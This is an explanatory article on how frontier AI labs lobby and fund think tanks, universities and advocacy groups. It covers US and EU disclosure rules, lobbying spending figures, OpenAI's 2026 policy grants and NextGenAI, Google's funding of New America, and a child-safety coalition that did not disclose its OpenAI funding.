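# How AI labs lobby and engage with safety organisations, universities and think tanks

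## Labs, outside groups and what counts as lobbying

A frontier AI lab, or "lab" for short, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Lawmakers seldom have the technical knowledge to regulate these companies alone, and much of their advice comes from AI safety organisations, university centres and think tanks. The labs give these groups grants and free or early access to models, ask them for advice, hire their staff, and sometimes oppose them on a bill.

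Some of this activity is lobbying, an attempt to influence legislation or official decisions. Much of the rest is called stakeholder engagement, which is a lab's organised contact with outside groups through grants, consultation, events, access and joint projects. The difference matters because lobbying creates records that engagement mostly does not. In Washington, a lab must report its lobbying spending every quarter, but it usually doesn't have to report paying for a professor's research or flying twenty policy analysts to a workshop.

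### Who is involved

Every large lab employs people to deal with governments. OpenAI calls its team Global Affairs, and Anthropic advertises many of its policy jobs under the heading External Affairs. Google and Meta had lobbying offices in Washington and Brussels long before they offered chatbots.

The outside groups fall roughly into three kinds: AI safety organisations, academic centres and think tanks. An AI safety organisation, usually a nonprofit, studies or campaigns on severe risks from AI. METR tests what AI models can do without human help, and the Center for AI Safety combines research with public advocacy. Such groups are funded mainly by grants from foundations and wealthy individuals. An academic centre is a university unit with its own budget and donors, such as the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI or the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its money comes from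 the university, government research grants, foundations and companies. Think tanks produce policy research and proposals for lawmakers and officials. RAND earns most of its income from government contracts, while the Brookings Institution relies more on gifts and its endowment. These kinds can overlap, as with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank within Georgetown University.

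American tax law classifies these groups differently. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity, whose donors can deduct their gifts. It may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation that may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction and can usually stay anonymous. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must name its donors. Some groups operate through more than one type of organisation. The Center for AI Safety, for example, is a charity with an affiliated 501(c)(4) for political work. Election spending is legally separate from lobbying, and much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and rich individuals in the industry have put over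 $180 million into super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors ahead of the 2026 midterms.

### What the work consists of, and what each side wants

Job advertisements give a good idea of what engagement involves day to day, and Anthropic has published several. One post, in its *External Affairs* notice for US federal policy, is a conventional government relations job. The person deals mainly with policymakers in Congress and the executive branch, and writes policy papers.

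Other posts involve working with outside groups. Anthropic's *External Affairs Manager* (2026) describes a job building and managing the company's relationships with "think tanks, academic institutions, and advocacy groups". The manager is responsible for a defined set of organisations, gives them access to the company's technical expertise and policy thinking, and reports back on shifts in their sentiment and new positions they take. Anthropic also wants someone who can "activate those relationships when they can advance specific policy outcomes". A more senior post, described in Anthropic's *External Affairs, Director Federal Policy Coalitions*, involves recruiting coalition partners and coordinating advocacy campaigns across several organisations.

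These job notices come from one lab and record only what it intends, but they show fairly plainly what a lab hopes to gain. It wants allies who will support a bill in their own name, and the credibility they bring, because a senator will discount a company's view of its own regulation but may not discount a scholar's. It wants to hear criticism early enough to answer it or change course. It also wants expertise that its machine-learning engineers may not have, such as knowledge of export law or pathogens.

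Outside groups work with labs partly for money. Model access can matter as much to a research group, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Groups also want information about what is coming, and many want to change how the lab behaves, which is easier if the lab will talk to them. Either side may make the first approach. Anthropic has advertised a policy partnerships job that includes evaluating and prioritising "inbound requests from third parties", so the company receives enough requests to need someone to sort them.

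### What the law counts as lobbying

The main American rule is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Clerk of the U.S. House, sets out the Act's definitions, which build on one another.

- A *lobbying contact* is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about matters such as legislation, regulation or federal programmes. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff and senior political appointees. Most career civil servants are not on the list.
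- *Lobbying activities* are those contacts plus the work behind them, including research, provided that the person doing the work intends it at the time for use in contacts.
- A *lobbyist* is a paid person who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period.

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with a lobbyist on staff must register once it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. Both thresholds date from January 2025. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* explains that the act also covers charities and 501(c)(4) groups, and that it requires them to disclose their lobbying but does not limit it.

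The Clerk of the U.S. House illustrates the 20 percent test with a law firm where one lawyer spends 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying activities, including some contacts with officials, and a colleague spends 25 percent but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns from the work. A think tank expert who mainly writes papers and briefs congressional staff a few times a year will often fall below 20 percent too.

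In Brussels, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission share a Transparency Register. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) applies the register to any activity that aims to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. Its examples include organising or attending events, answering consultations, running grassroots campaigns, and "commissioning and carrying out research". The register has no minimum for time or money spent, and its lowest bracket for annual costs is "under €10,000". Registration is formally voluntary, but the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025) describes it as mandatory for key lobbying activities because the institutions make those activities conditional on it.

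The European list is wider but has exceptions. Supplying facts, data or expertise in reply to a direct and specific request from an EU institution does not count as lobbying. Spontaneous or purely social meetings with officials do not count either.

The following table applies the two sets of rules to things that labs and outside groups commonly do.

| Activity | US Lobbying Disclosure Act | EU Transparency Register |
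|---|---|---|
| A lab's employee discusses a bill with legislative staff | A lobbying contact | Covered |
| A lab gives a university centre a general research grant | Outside: nobody has contacted an official | Outside, unless the lab commissions the research to influence EU policy |
| A lab hosts a workshop for researchers and officials | Hosting is not a contact; pressing a covered official about a bill there can be | Covered if the aim is to influence policy |
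| A scholar with lab funding briefs legislative staff | Not the lab's lobbying unless the scholar speaks on its behalf; the scholar's employer reports only if it meets the tests itself | May be covered as the scholar's or employer's own activity; outside if an institution specifically asked for the expertise |
| A company urges voters to write to their representatives | Outside the Act's own definition | Covered |

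Research grants are hard to classify because the classification depends on what people intended when they did the work, which an outsider can rarely check. If a lab paid for a study in order to give it to a Senate office, the study would be background work for a lobbying contact, and its cost would belong in the lab's lobbying report. The cost would not belong there if the lab paid for the study out of general interest and its lobbyists used it a year later.

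A similar problem arises when a lab contributes to a coalition that lobbies. The coalition has to name the lab in its registration as an affiliated organisation only if the lab gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and also takes an active part in planning or supervising it. The Clerk of the U.S. House treats donating or paying dues alone as passive. Under the European rules, a registered recipient that does not represent commercial interests must name every contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of its budget. A lab's grant to a small Brussels nonprofit could therefore appear in the register even if the lab declares nothing, while a similar grant that made up 3 percent of a large institute's budget would not.

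### How much the companies report

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the most recent tally, comes from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. Another version of the article gives 23 and 61 percent. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Nvidia makes the chips that labs train their models on and is not itself a lab, but it lobbies on some of the same questions.

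Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists the amounts in the companies' separate filings as $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. These sum to $5.79 million, not $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia reports under tax-code definitions, which include state and grassroots lobbying, while the two labs report under the lobbying law, which leaves those out. This makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why their amounts fall short of the total. It is more likely, though unconfirmed, that POGO's figure also includes what outside lobbying firms reported earning from the three companies. Each company already has to count those payments in its own report, so adding them again would count some money twice.

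Lobbying spending rose from the second quarter to the third, whether or not the chip maker Nvidia is counted. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives second-quarter figures of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.25 million for Nvidia. The three companies' combined spending was about 31 percent higher in the third-quarter filings, and Nvidia accounted for around two-thirds of the increase. Spending by the two labs alone rose 15 percent, from $3.17 million to $3.64 million.

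The labs' lobbying spending has grown steeply over a longer period. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, the year it began lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It now spends ten times that in a quarter, but still much less than the older technology companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta, which is a lab but also has social networks to defend, spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. That is slightly more than the combined spending that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported.

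Broader counts of AI lobbying are less informative about the labs because they include many other organisations. Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 people lobbying on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, as Energy Daily reported. But Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, so it must include many lobbyists whose clients have never trained a model. The European figure of €151 million, from Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), has the same weakness because it covers the whole digital industry.

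These totals don't show which way the companies were pushing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though the same article notes that company positions vary and some favour more oversight. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). The filings list the bills a lab discussed and the agencies it contacted, but not the think tanks it funded.

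### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend much of their time on legislators who already agree with them. Political scientists long described lobbying as either trading favours for votes or persuading legislators with information, but neither account easily explains why lobbyists would spend so much time on legislators whose support they already have. People who worry about lab money often have a similar view of it, in which the lab pays and the recipient changes its mind or keeps quiet.

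In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed an explanation for why lobbyists visit legislators who already agree with them. In their model, a lobbyist supplies policy information, political intelligence and labour to a legislator who shares the lobbyist's goal but lacks the time and staff to pursue it. The help works like a matching grant. Suppose a senator's office has ten hours to divide between an AI bill and a farm bill, and gives each five. If a lobbyist matches every hour spent on the AI bill with an hour of drafting or research, that bill gets ten hours of work without any change in the senator's opinions. More generally, if the office spends *a* hours on the bill and the lobbyist matches them at a rate *m*, the bill gets (1 + *m*)*a* hours of work. An opponent would spend no time advancing the bill, so *a* is zero and the lobbyist's match adds nothing.

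Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who writes on money in politics, sees a danger even in lobbyists helping legislators do what they already want to do. In Matthew Yglesias's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues and find that help is available for only some of them. They drift towards the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests also support, which changes what gets done without anyone taking a bribe.

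Hall and Deardorff wrote about legislators, but their theory can be extended by analogy, in most respects, to think tanks and research groups, which also have more questions they would like to work on than staff to do it. A lab that wants more research on export controls, for example, can find a scholar who already favours them and pay for two assistants, rather than trying to convert a sceptic. The scholar's conclusions stay the same and remain sincere, while the number of papers and briefings goes up. A lab can benefit from helping a group in this way even if they agree only on that one issue. Anthropic's coalition notice fits this reading, since it describes seeking out groups that can help advance particular outcomes, and Anthropic wants them from across "the ideological spectrum".

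The two theories also predict different things. If labs buy opinions, recipients should change their positions after receiving money. If labs subsidise allies, recipients should keep their positions but produce more work, and groups without grants should fall behind in output. Finding no changes of position therefore does not show that the money had no effect.

The analogy is weakest on dependence. A senator draws a salary whichever lobbyists call, and can do without any one of them. A small research group with a single large funder may have to close if the funder leaves. Even without an instruction or a hint from the funder, its director may think about next year's renewal before publishing something harsh. The subsidy theory doesn't account for that worry, but the older theory of bought opinions does.

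## Lab grants to think tanks

How much a grant can influence a think tank depends on the grant's size, its terms and who chose the subject. Labs rarely publish all three. OpenAI published more than most labs about the policy grants it awarded in 2026, including the application form and a summary of every winning project, so readers can follow most of that programme from start to finish.

### OpenAI's 2026 grants: topic and selection

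In April 2026 OpenAI released a short policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. The Decoder reported that the paper's proposals included a public wealth fund, a four-day working week and higher capital gains taxes for top earners. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) also highlighted a fast-response safety net and faster development of the electrical grid. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics saw the ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism", and Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, treated the paper as marketing.

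OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for free use of its models. The company also planned to host discussions at the OpenAI Workshop, a new venue in Washington.

OpenAI set the topic. Its application form, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), told applicants to identify which proposal from OpenAI's paper their work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". An applicant could argue that a public wealth fund is a bad idea, but would have had trouble getting money for a subject the paper left out. Within those limits, applicants wrote their own research questions, chose their methods, and drew up their own budgets and lists of outputs.

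OpenAI also chose the winners. It told applicants that it wanted rigorous methods, a feasible plan and outputs useful to the public, but the form names no outside judges. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which announced the awards on 17 August, reports that more than 400 people and organisations responded. If all of them had applied, the 14 winners would represent a success rate of about 3.5 percent, but the real rate may well have been higher because some of the responses were probably comments rather than applications. OpenAI had already reported more than 400 responses on 9 June, when it closed an email inbox originally meant for feedback, and the application portal stayed open until 28 June.

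Ten of the 14 winners are policy organisations. The other four are a mathematics institute and a university hospital in Brazil, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Yonsei University in South Korea. Nine projects deal with the economy and five with what OpenAI calls a more resilient society.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, will work with the liberal Urban Institute on a commission on AI and American jobs. The commission will write scenarios for low, moderate and high disruption, and match each to warning signs and policy responses. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), which is close to centrist Democrats, will design benefits that stay with workers when they change jobs, including "livelihood insurance" that pays out when AI or something else disrupts a whole occupation. The Tax Foundation will study how government revenue would change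 if income shifts from wages to profits and capital gains.

Some of the resilience projects are closer to the concerns of AI safety organisations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological dangers, will study whether countries can legally share information about AI's biological risks. The Institute for Security and Technology will try to define "uncontrolled" self-improvement by an AI system and the point at which companies and governments should respond.

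### Terms, publication and promotion

OpenAI describes the grant recipients as independent and invites them to challenge its assumptions. But neither the application form nor the awards announcement specifies whether OpenAI may read drafts or ask for changes, who owns the data, or what happens if a recipient wants to publish something that embarrasses the company. The individual contracts may settle these questions in the recipients' favour, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement, which also omits how much each project received.

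OpenAI has made clearer promises about other research funding. In November 2026 it committed $2 million to a scientific network studying AI and children. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* describes the aim as building shared tools for measuring risks and opportunities. The research teams will keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). A funder that never meant to interfere gives up little by making such a promise, and researchers can cite it in a dispute.

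OpenAI's *Teen development research grants* (2026) lists independence as a selection criterion and defines it as the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies. A panel of internal experts and advisors reviews the applications. OpenAI may prefer research involving ChatGPT and may require recipients to sign a grant agreement.

Recipients in the policy programme produce the results themselves. The Tax Foundation plans a white paper with supporting calculations, while the European Centre for International Political Economy plans a report, shorter pieces and a public webinar. The Institute for Security and Technology has promised a public executive summary, along with a scheme for classifying incidents and procedures for escalating them. It may hold back some detail, which could be sensible for work on how labs and governments would handle an emergency. The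 projects last six months, the minimum in the 6 to 12 month range OpenAI had given applicants, and results are due in 2027.

OpenAI publicised the programme months before any recipient had published a finding. It gave the details first to Semafor, a news outlet widely read in Washington. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that the recipients came from "across the political spectrum" and quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, on the need for policy ideas as ambitious as the technology. OpenAI's own announcement also mentioned that a billion people use ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore got favourable coverage and had its name linked with several respected institutions. The recipients will decide how to promote their own work when it is ready, though OpenAI can promote whichever results it likes best.

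### What $71,000 buys

One million dollars divided among 14 projects averages about $71,000 each, though the actual awards may vary a lot. If OpenAI divided the full amount of credits evenly, each project would also get about $71,000 worth of model use. The credits should cost OpenAI less than their face value, since it is giving away its own product. They are also worth more to some recipients than to others. Nanyang Technological University, which plans to use AI agents to simulate how households respond to government payments, could use a lot of credits, while a lawyer comparing tax rules would probably need very few.

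In cash, $71,000 might pay for one policy researcher for six months, with some overheads. AEI has spent roughly $60 million a year recently, so an average award would be about 0.1 percent of its budget, and it has to share the project with the Urban Institute. AEI seems very unlikely to change its view of labour policy for that amount. The same award would be 7 percent of the budget of a group that spends $1 million a year, and somebody there could lose their job if the funding ended.

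The programme is also small by OpenAI's standards. Its cash budget is about two-thirds of what the company reported spending on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gives away far more. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a first round of $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations, or about $195,000 each. The think tanks received less on average, and their grants were for a specific project tied to OpenAI's paper.

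The worry about renewal applies to small grants too, since a think tank that does well on a $71,000 project can hope for a larger one. But there is no public evidence that any of the 14 recipients has softened its work to please OpenAI.

### Google and Anthropic

Three years earlier, in September 2023, Google had launched a larger programme, the Digital Futures Project. Its charitable arm, Google.org, provided a $20 million fund for think tanks and academic institutions studying AI. The first recipients included the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for a New American Security, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the R Street Institute. Google asked broad questions about AI's effects on global security, work and the economy, and about which forms of governance would encourage responsible development. Unlike OpenAI later, Google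 did not tie the grants to a list of its own policy proposals.

Google's $20 million was enough for grants many times larger than OpenAI's, even with the further recipients it planned to add in other countries. A think tank could use a grant of that size to hire people and build a programme around them. The Institute for Security and Technology was among Google's first recipients in 2023 and is now on OpenAI's list too. A think tank with several corporate funders depends less on any one of them, but on some questions the funders may all want the same thing.

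Anthropic has concentrated on empirical economics. Its Economic Futures Program, announced in June 2025, offered grants of roughly $10,000 to $50,000, plus model credits, for research on how AI affects jobs, productivity and the wider economy. These grants typically go to economists working with data, while OpenAI's more often go to institutions with policy proposals. A researcher who measures what happened to wages has less room to please a funder than one who recommends a tax system, provided that others can check the methods and data, but Anthropic still decides which questions to fund. Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, which includes data on how people use its Claude models, and economists can use those data without taking a grant.

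### Who discloses the money

OpenAI's 14 projects have not yet produced their final papers, so nobody can check whether those papers name OpenAI as a funder. OpenAI has named every recipient. PPI reposted the Semafor story on its website, where visitors can learn about the funding (Progressive Policy Institute, *PPI in Semafor*, 2026). Stating the source and amount in the project's eventual report would be more useful, because a congressional aide who reads the report in 2027 is unlikely to look up a news item from the previous August.

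Think tanks differ in how much they disclose about general donors, whose money supports the whole institution rather than a particular study. Brookings lists its donors, including Google, by size of gift, and has often added a note about Google's support to articles that discuss the company. New America and the Center for Strategic and International Studies also list donors by size bracket. AEI has traditionally not published a full list, so the public may learn of a lab's gift only if the lab announces it.

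A general donor list shows that a lab gave money, and usually gives the amount as a wide range, but doesn't show what the money paid for. A funding note in a paper covers only that study and may omit a much larger gift to the same institution. Readers need both to judge a conflict of interest, which is a tie that gives a researcher a reason to favour one conclusion, whether or not it affects their findings.

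### Google and New America

The best-known accusation that a technology company pressured a think tank dates from 2017 and concerns New America, in Washington, which Google had supported for years. Its Open Markets team, led by Barry Lynn, studied monopoly power and had become a prominent critic of Google. On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn published a statement on New America's website that welcomed the fine and urged American regulators to follow.

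Two months later the New York Times reported that New America was expelling Lynn's team of about ten people. The newspaper said New America had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and from his family's foundation. Schmidt had also chaired New America's board. The newspaper reported that he had told Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, that he was displeased with the statement, which disappeared from the website for some hours before returning. Slaughter then told Lynn that his team and New America should part ways. Lynn said that Google did not like his work and New America gave in.

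Slaughter denied this. She said she had parted with Lynn because he repeatedly failed to be open and cooperative with his colleagues, not because of the content of his work. Google denied that it or Schmidt had played any part in the decision. In New America's defence, it had hosted Lynn's criticism of Google for years while taking Google's money, and it put his statement back on the website.

Emails the newspaper obtained make Slaughter's account harder to accept in full. A year earlier, before an Open Markets conference on monopolies, she wrote to Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and asked him to consider how he was endangering funding for others. So the think tank's president was thinking about a donor when she managed one of its critics. This does not prove that Google asked for anything, and no published document shows that it demanded the team's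 removal. Slaughter could also have been right that Lynn was difficult to work with. Both explanations may be partly true, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each mattered.

New America lost Lynn's team, which carried on as the independent Open Markets Institute and kept criticising Google. The average size of OpenAI's grants is some reassurance by comparison. The $21 million New America received averaged over $1 million a year for 18 years, so each year it got about 16 times an average OpenAI award, and one of the donors had led its board. No lab has publicly documented ties that deep to any of the 14 recipients through this programme.

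### Money that recipients or allies did not know about

In spring 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was funding the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a California group promoting child-safety rules for AI. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which recounts the Standard's report, describes the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI. The coalition had emailed child-safety organisations to ask for support, but did not mention OpenAI in the emails or in its website's marketing. An unnamed nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading". At least two members left after learning of the connection, according to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, a French account of the same report.

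This was a campaign, not a research grant. *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* (Wilkins) describes child-safety advocates whom the coalition asked to endorse policy proposals, although its headline calls them research groups. Nothing in these reports shows OpenAI secretly paying a think tank for a paper. Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act, the measure behind the campaign. That is ten times the cash in the think-tank programme.

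OpenAI and members of the coalition told the Standard that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on AI and child safety. That defends their goal but doesn't explain the emails, and OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions. A better defence is that OpenAI's tie to the coalition was on the public record. Common Sense Media (2026), the children's advocacy group that wrote the measure, had announced its alliance with OpenAI in January. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing from the same month, gives the coalition a registered name that includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anybody who searched California's records could have found this, but the people who received the emails apparently had no reason to search, and the coalition could have told them in one line.

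Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, signed the same filing. Earlier, when OpenAI subpoenaed small advocacy groups that opposed its restructuring, she had defended the subpoenas as a way to expose conflicts of interest, as The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported. OpenAI evidently thinks the public should know who pays for advocacy. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), OpenAI condemned astroturfing (presenting a paid campaign as a spontaneous movement) and promised to argue its case "in our own name". The statement did not mention the child-safety coalition.

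A second, disputed allegation is that OpenAI funded Build American AI, an advocacy group that does not have to disclose its donors and is affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future. The group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, wrote in a text message in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI denied giving the group money, and Leading the Future's spokesman said that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have donated $25 million to Leading the Future. The company says they gave it in a personal capacity. Leamer may have been counting the Brockmans' money as OpenAI's, which would reconcile the accounts, but nobody has confirmed this.

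### Does political balance protect independence?

A lab accused of buying influence can point to the range of its recipients. In OpenAI's case this answer is fairly convincing as far as the think tanks' conclusions go, because OpenAI could have chosen recipients more likely to support its proposals. The Tax Foundation generally favours lower and simpler taxes, and will judge tax options by criteria such as neutrality and economic efficiency. It could easily reject the higher capital gains taxes in OpenAI's paper. AEI and the Urban Institute are paired because they disagree about a good deal of social policy.

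The range of recipients is a less convincing defence of the agenda, because every applicant had to engage with something in OpenAI's paper. Two of the winning projects, at the European Centre for International Political Economy and the Brazilian mathematics institute, will study a "Right to AI", which matches the paper's argument that access to AI should be as basic as literacy or electricity. Such a right would also bring OpenAI more customers. Conservative and progressive recipients can disagree sincerely about how to share the gains from AI, but none of the 14 project summaries mentions AI developers' legal liability for harm they cause, antitrust action against them, or a licence to train powerful models.

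OpenAI could reasonably reply that foundations choose subjects too, and that no funder has to pay for research on everything. AEI can study liability with the other 99.9 percent of its budget. The agenda also includes topics that are awkward for a lab, such as uncontrolled self-improvement and taxes on the capital gains that its shareholders hope to make. But a foundation usually has no product that the research might lead Congress to regulate, and a small think tank has fewer other projects in which to study what a grant leaves out. If several labs fund the same kinds of question year after year, their choice of recipients can also change what a whole field works on, even when every author is free to disagree.

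OpenAI could cheaply test its defence in a second round of grants by accepting proposals on any aspect of AI policy, letting outside reviewers choose among them, and publishing the grant agreements with the awards. The think tanks would still know who was paying, but OpenAI would no longer decide which of its ideas they had to discuss.

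## Lab support for university centres

A tenured professor is less vulnerable than the director of a small think tank, because she keeps her job if a funder leaves. Her doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers usually lack that security, since many of their salaries come from short-term grants. Her group also needs computing power and access to AI models, and few universities can afford as much of either as the labs have. A lab can help with any of these costs, and the form of that help affects how much say it gets in the research.

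### Forms of support

The simplest form of support is an unrestricted gift, where a company gives money to a centre or a professor's group without asking for a particular project in return. Under a sponsored research contract, the company pays for a defined project with a budget, a timetable and an agreed plan of work.

Companies can also pay an annual fee to join a corporate affiliate programme. Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs* lists the usual benefits as easier access to faculty and students, annual meetings, copies of publications and opportunities to recruit.

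Some support pays for people. A donor endows a post by giving the university a lump sum to invest, and the returns pay a professor's salary. At a typical payout of 4 to 5 percent, $5 million would produce $200,000 to $250,000 a year indefinitely. A fellowship covers a doctoral student's fees and living costs for a few years. In a joint appointment, a professor also works for the company, as Yann LeCun of New York University did for years at Meta.

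A lab can also give a centre computing power or credits to use its models. The AAU, an association of research universities, points out that researchers normally pay to use a lab's most advanced models.

The table shows the usual arrangements at American research universities, though individual contracts can differ.

| Form | Who chooses the question | Who owns the results | May the company review a paper first? |
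|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | The centre or professor | The university or researcher | No |
| Sponsored research contract | The professor and company, by negotiation | Usually the university, often with an option for the company to license inventions | Usually, for 30 to 90 days, to remove its secrets or file patents, but not to veto the paper |
| Affiliate programme | The centre, sometimes after requests from members | The university | Not normally |
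| Endowed post | The professor | The university or professor | No |
| Student fellowship | The student and supervisor, though the company may pick the winners | The university or student | Not normally, unless the student also works at the company |
| Joint appointment | The company for its own projects, the professor for the rest | Depends on which job produced the work | Yes, for company projects |
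| Credits or computing | The researcher, within the programme's limits | Usually the university or researcher | Not normally |

A centre that depends on yearly gifts may be more exposed to company pressure than one with a three-year contract, even though gifts look safest in this table. The company has no legal right to influence the work, but it can stop giving after any year. An endowed post avoids this problem because the donor has already handed over the money.

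### NextGenAI

In March 2025, OpenAI launched NextGenAI, a consortium backed by $50 million in research grants, computing funds and model access. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) names 15 partners, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford and the California State University system, as well as Boston Children's Hospital and the Boston Public Library. The announcement does not break the total down by partner, or into cash and credits. An equal split would give each partner about $3.3 million.

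The University of Michigan has published more detail than most. Its *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* describes research grants, model credits, joint projects with OpenAI, and money for computing that the university can spend with any provider. The call for proposals, reproduced on the grant-search site Granted AI, offered up to $50,000 for small projects and up to $100,000 for medium ones, each lasting 12 months. Michigan expected to fund five small projects and two medium ones at first, which would cost at most $450,000. (Granted AI's own summary gives $150,000 per project, which does not match the call.) Both limits included the university's 56 percent charge for overheads, so a $50,000 grant left about $32,000 for research. Concentrate's *U-M joins new OpenAI initiative to advance AI research and education* reports that the money could support students, but $32,000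 would cover only part of a doctoral student's costs for a full year.

OpenAI helped to choose the Michigan projects. A committee of university faculty and staff drew up a shortlist, discussed it with OpenAI's representatives and made the decision jointly with them. One criterion was how well a proposal used the collaboration with OpenAI, including access to its models. The call invited work on AI's effects on society, so critical research was eligible. But a professor who wanted to study, for example, whether universities should avoid depending on OpenAI would have needed OpenAI's agreement to get the money.

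The partners did not all use the same process. The University of Mississippi's *UM Joins International Collective to Advance AI in Education, Research* (2025) describes a competition that one of the university's centres would run. At Oxford, which signed up for five years, the grants are for researchers "working on collaborative projects with OpenAI", according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*. Oxford academics who do not collaborate with OpenAI are apparently ineligible.

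Texas A&M used NextGenAI credits for research on teaching people about generative AI. Its data science institute, TAMIDS, planned up to 10 projects in *Generative AI Research for Education*. TAMIDS's *2025 Call GenAI Research for Education* (2025) required researchers to use the credits within a year and only for research related to generative AI literacy. It also barred them from using data covered by federal privacy laws on student and health records. TAMIDS added up to $2,000 per project in unrestricted cash. The university may have chosen the subject itself, but OpenAI still benefits from research that helps more students use products like its own.

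None of these announcements covers who owns the results or whether OpenAI may read papers before publication, though the contracts presumably do. Several partners are public universities, so a journalist or professor could request the contracts under state public records laws.

OpenAI accepted a smaller role in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the institute oversees the existing selection process, and OpenAI said its money would not influence that process. OpenAI could have run NextGenAI the same way, with each university choosing its own projects.

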